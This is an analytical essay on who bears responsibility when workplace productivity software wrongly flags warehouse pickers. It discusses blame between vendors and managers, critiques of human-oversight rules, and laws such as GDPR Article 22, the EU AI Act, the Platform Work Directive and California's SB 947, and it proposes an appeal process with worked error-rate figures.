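Suppose a picker gets a warning because her scanner was offline for 14 hours. If the software counts lost connections as idle time and the manual doesn't say so, the vendor is mainly to blame. If the manual explains the problem and offers a setting that excludes incomplete weeks, but the company left it off, the company is mainly to blame. A senior manager who keeps the fault log off the screen, or allows only two minutes per file, is responsible for what the shift manager misses as a result. The shift manager deserves most of the blame only if the log was on the screen and there was time to read it. Two of these parties can each be fully to blame for the same warning, since blaming one doesn't excuse the other.

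The picker can't be expected to work out which of these happened, so the employer should answer to her for all of them and settle with the vendor afterwards. It can do this only if the contract gives it access to logs, notice of software changes, and help explaining a score.

Vendors can face claims directly too. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a job applicant, pursue a claim that Workday, which sells recruitment software, had acted as an agent of the employers who rejected him. The judge did not decide whether anyone had discriminated.

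### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest an automated system often takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares this person to the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the people inside.

Two of Elish's cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but a control room lamp showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people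 on board died. She thinks public accounts of both accidents dwelt on human error and gave too little weight to designs that made the errors likely.

The warehouse company could unintentionally create a crumple zone, in which shift managers take the blame for the system's errors, if it overloads those managers and then presents their signatures as evidence when a dismissed picker sues.

One reply to Elish is that the person closest to the failure sometimes deserves the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators criticised Uber's safety procedures and found that the software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The outcome fits Elish's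 argument, but the driver could have watched the road.

Software can also shield people from blame, as Albright suggests it did for judges in Kentucky. Whether the person or the software is blamed probably depends on who investigates and who holds the records. A company should therefore record what each party knew at the time, rather than try to protect managers in general.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

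Ben Green (2022) thinks that requiring human oversight can make things worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, insist on the official's discretion, or require the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to wrong advice and override right advice. He concludes that the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial tool by promising that a person will check it, and the vendor and the agency's leaders can then leave the responsibility to that person.

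Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that tests support the proposed oversight. The public or its representatives would then review and approve this justification.

Green's first step is too strong if it is meant to cover every system. The child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial used a score well, and the hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores. He could reply that both groups worked in unusually good conditions, and that his proposal asks for this kind of evidence.

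The second step depends on what would happen without the rule. If an agency would have used the tool anyway, with no human check, even a weak oversight rule gives people something to enforce, as it did for the Uber drivers in Amsterdam. Green's objection is more persuasive where nobody would have accepted the tool without the promise of a human check. In both cases, he is right to put the burden of proof on the organization that relies on human review. The warehouse company should not cite its managers' reviews as a safeguard until those managers have caught a good share of errors planted to test them.

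### What the laws require of the person

Legislators have mostly not followed Green. Their laws require a person to be involved in the decision, but use different tests for whether that involvement is enough. The table assumes the warehouse company has a site in each place.

| Law | Legal test | Effect on the weekly list |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a significant decision rests solely on automated processing | Probably covers dismissals that managers merely sign; less clearly a single warning |
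| UK law since 2025 | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | Much the same, with more freedom to automate |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether the software is a high-risk AI system | Possibly none, because the list is simple arithmetic |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Whether a digital platform organises the work | None, because the pickers are ordinary employees |
| California's SB 947 | Whether the employer relies solely or primarily on the output | A person must corroborate warnings that rest mainly on the list |
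| New South Wales safety law | Whether digital work systems put health or safety at risk | Can apply however carefully managers review each case |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, so designers should check the text in force.

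In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice limited companies' ability to avoid Article 22 by buying scores from someone else. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and said the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency could deny having decided anything, and the lender would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

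The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The ruling leaves open how much less reliance would still count as strong. In the earlier review of 200 flagged cases, managers issued warnings in 80%. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that shows strong reliance, and a rate of agreement alone shouldn't settle the question.

In a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court also ruled that a person can demand a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret has to submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

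The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how much the decision relied on profiling. The wording makes it harder to pass off a token signature as human involvement. But the act permits most automated decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records, provided people receive information about the decision and can give their views, get a human to intervene and contest it.

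The AI Act divides duties more clearly than the data protection laws do. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell workers before it uses the system on them. A company that builds the system it uses has both sets of duties. For employment systems, these duties start on 2 December 2027; an amendment postponed them from August 2026.

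The act's high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, but only if they count as AI. A tool that only divides scans by hours and sorts the results probably doesn't qualify. The company could therefore avoid all these duties by using a cruder tool, even if the results are worse for pickers.

New South Wales's Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 requires businesses to consider whether software that allocates work creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, intrusive monitoring or discriminatory decisions. Authorised union officials can inspect a system when they suspect a breach. This is the only law in the table that directly addresses the rate target. A business that reviewed each warning perfectly would still not satisfy the Act if the target itself made pickers run.

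### The Platform Work Directive and the gap beside it

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives the strongest rights of any law in the table, but only to people who work through platforms. Its recitals describe workers who often don't know the reasons for automated decisions and can't discuss or contest them with anyone. Most of its rules on algorithms also protect the self-employed.

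Article 10 requires that a person make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and must give those staff the authority to override the systems without being punished for it. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

Article 11 requires the platform to give the worker a written statement of reasons by the day a suspension or closure takes effect, and to provide a contact person who can discuss the facts. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can include changing the system or ending its use.

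Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the EU Platform Work Directive into national law. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Eight states had published no draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would be late. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany's upper house asked the government for a bill in September. Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) says the Czech Republic has a draft whose main provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027.

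The delay matters to workers because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A courier in Berlin whose account closes tomorrow still has to rely on the GDPR and existing German law. The Commission can take late governments to court, which may lead to fines. Human Rights Watch suspects some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the directive, as employers' groups have asked.

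The directive does not cover warehouse pickers, and the AI Act may not either. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* adds that a system can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets. The article calls for the planned Quality Jobs Act to fill the gap by requiring independent human review and keeping employers responsible for software they buy.

The Commission's consultation on that act ran until 28 September. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push* lists transparency in automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring among the ideas in the consultation. The Commission had still not published a proposal by 1 December 2026, according to EFBWW, a federation of construction unions. Even after it does, the Parliament and member states would still have to agree on a text, so employers can't plan around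 the act yet.

### Corroborating a score from the same data

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers ordinary employment from 1 July 2027. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies to software that uses methods such as data analytics or machine learning to produce a score, classification or recommendation. It excludes calculators and databases, but the company would have a weak argument that its list is only a calculation, because the software ranks people and proposes them for discipline.

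An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If it relies primarily on the output, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". If the person can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

If a reviewer checks the picker's rate of 65 items an hour by dividing the same scans by the same hours, the result will be 65 again, whether the picker was slow or her scanner was offline. The check therefore provides no evidence about which was true.

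The earlier figures for fifty flagged pickers show the difference that separate evidence makes.

| Corroboration | Warnings left | Deserved | Share deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 38 | 76% |
| Recalculating the rate from the same scans and hours | 50 | 38 | 76% |
| Checking the fault log | 40 | 36 | 90% |

A reviewer who checks the same data the software used can still catch a program that mishandles good data, like the one that miscalculated its inputs in Allegheny County. Those data can also contain detail that the score left out. The times of individual scans would show a 14-hour gap, which might lead the reviewer to ask questions, though only the fault log shows whether the gap was a fault or a rest. This check adds nothing when the software correctly processes data that are wrong or misleading.

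Other sources may be less independent than they look. SB 947 lists managers' evaluations and personnel files as possible corroboration, but a manager may have called someone slow in an evaluation because they had seen the weekly list, and the file may contain two earlier warnings based on the same list. A reviewer should check where the facts in each document came from, because three records that all trace back to one scanner amount to one piece of evidence.

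The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) advises that a manager will need to look at evaluations, files, work and interviews. That is good advice, but it goes beyond the bill, which lists these only as things that supporting information "may include". According to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's analysis, *SB 947* (2026), an earlier version of the bill required an independent investigation. Merely repeating the calculation would not have met that requirement.

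The law is stronger on the burden of proof. Once a worker shows that an employer used such a system for discipline, the employer must show that it either did not rely primarily on the output or followed the rules. A rule like this would have helped the Meta plaintiffs.

Workers also get a written notice that software was the main basis for the decision and that a person corroborated it, plus a contact for questions. On request, they can get a description of their own data. But the notice comes only with the decision, and SB 947 gives no right to an appeal. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* reports that legislators removed protections for gig workers and a requirement for advance notice, which Newsom had objected to. The final text doesn't mention gig workers, but it protects only employees, so it excludes people who are lawfully self-employed.

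The penalty is $500 per violation. At $30 an hour, a manager's twenty-minute review costs $10, so even a company that cared only about money should do the review if skipping it carries more than a 2% chance of a penalty. That chance depends on the state's inspectors. The National Law Review points out that workers can't claim lost wages under the act, so a picker who wrongly loses a month's pay can't recover it this way.

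California already bars employers from punishing warehouse workers for missing a quota that leaves no time for the toilet or prevents compliance with safety law, according to a California Senate analysis, and SB 947 leaves that protection in place. Ranking workers against each other doesn't necessarily avoid the quota law. In 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon contested the fine, saying that it evaluated workers against their peers and set no fixed quotas. A list that always flags the lowest 5% could lead to the same dispute, and pickers can't know in advance what rate will keep them off it.

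### An appeal for a disciplined picker

The company can do better than these minimums by borrowing the platform directive's deadlines for its own employees.

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Day of the warning | Gives the picker the notice, the reasons and the data. The warning doesn't yet count towards dismissal |
| Next 14 days | Accepts an appeal in writing, in person or through a representative, in the picker's own language |
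| Within 14 days of the appeal | A different reviewer speaks to the picker, decides and gives written reasons. If the company misses the deadline, the warning lapses |
| Within seven days of a successful appeal | Cancels the warning and everything that followed from it, and starts a search for similar cases |

The notice has to be specific enough for the picker to spot a mistake. "The software recorded 2,600 items in 40 hours and no scans between noon on Tuesday and the end of Wednesday's shift" would probably remind her that the scanner had failed, while "Your productivity was below the required standard" would not help her. She should also learn that the list flagged her, where the cut-off fell, what the manager checked and which record supports the warning. The company can leave colleagues' names out of the data.

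The company should have to show that the picker deserved the warning. Robodebt put the burden of proof on welfare recipients, many of whom no longer had the payslips to disprove a debt. A picker has even less chance of reconstructing a scanner's connection history.

The appeal reviewer should come from another site or department, and should not report to anyone whose bonus depends on the warehouse's speed. The reviewer needs the same time, evidence and authority as the original decision-maker. They read the records and the picker's account before the manager's reasons, to avoid anchoring on the first decision. They can cancel or reduce the penalty but not increase it, since otherwise people with good cases might be afraid to appeal.

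A first warning may not harm the picker while the appeal is pending, as long as the company doesn't withhold a bonus or good shifts. But the company should keep paying a dismissed picker until the appeal ends, because someone with rent due may otherwise have to take another job and drop a good appeal. If the company has a real safety concern, it can suspend the picker on full pay. At $800 a week, a two-week appeal costs $1,600. Some people who deserved dismissal will appeal just for the money, but the company can limit the cost by deciding quickly or letting pickers work during the appeal.

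A successful appeal should also change the system. If the scanner fault explains one picker's rate, the company searches all recent warnings for weeks with missing hours, cancels the ones it can't support, and changes the software to exclude such weeks. It also has to check what the cancelled warnings led to, because someone dismissed after a third warning may have had only two valid ones, which would remove the basis for the dismissal. In Robodebt, people won individual tribunal cases against income averaging, but the government kept using it on everyone else.

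### Errors that nobody contests

Appeals correct only the errors that people contest. In the earlier review of 200 flagged cases, about four weeks' worth, 34 of the managers' 160 warnings were undeserved. Suppose one in five of the wrongly warned pickers appeals, and one in twenty of those who deserved their warnings.

| | Undeserved warnings | Deserved warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | 34 | 126 |
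| Appealed | 7 | 6 |
| Cancelled on appeal | 6 | 0 |
| Still standing | 28 | 126 |

The reviewers decide 12 of the 13 appeals correctly, yet 28 of the 34 unjust warnings stand. If a company estimated the share of its warnings that were unjust by dividing successful appeals by total warnings, it would get 4%, while the real figure is 21%. Dividing by the number of appeals instead would give 46%, which is too high because people with good cases appeal more often.

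More generally, if E decisions are wrong, a share a of the affected people appeal, and a share u of those appeals succeed, the number of errors left is

E × (1 − a × u)

In this example, perfect reviewers would correct one more warning, while doubling the share of wrongly warned pickers who appeal would correct about six more. Clear notices and help from a representative are therefore likely to lead to more corrections than a better-qualified reviewer would.

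One in five may well be optimistic. When private Medicare insurers refused treatment requests in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed more than 80% of those appealed, according to KFF, an American health-policy research group. The unappealed cases were probably weaker on average, so the 80% doesn't apply to them, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of those refusals were correct. People may not know they can appeal, or may think it isn't worth the trouble. A picker may also fear being marked as difficult, or may have already left.

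The company will find these errors only if it looks for them. A supervisor already judges a random sample of files to give managers feedback. The same sample can be used to find these errors if it includes 12 uncontested warnings every four weeks, which take four hours to read. In the example, 27 of the 147 uncontested warnings are undeserved, so the supervisor would find about two a month. After a year, the supervisor would have read 156 uncontested warnings, enough for the company to know the error rate to within about six percentage points. The company should cancel every undeserved warning it finds, without waiting for the picker to ask.
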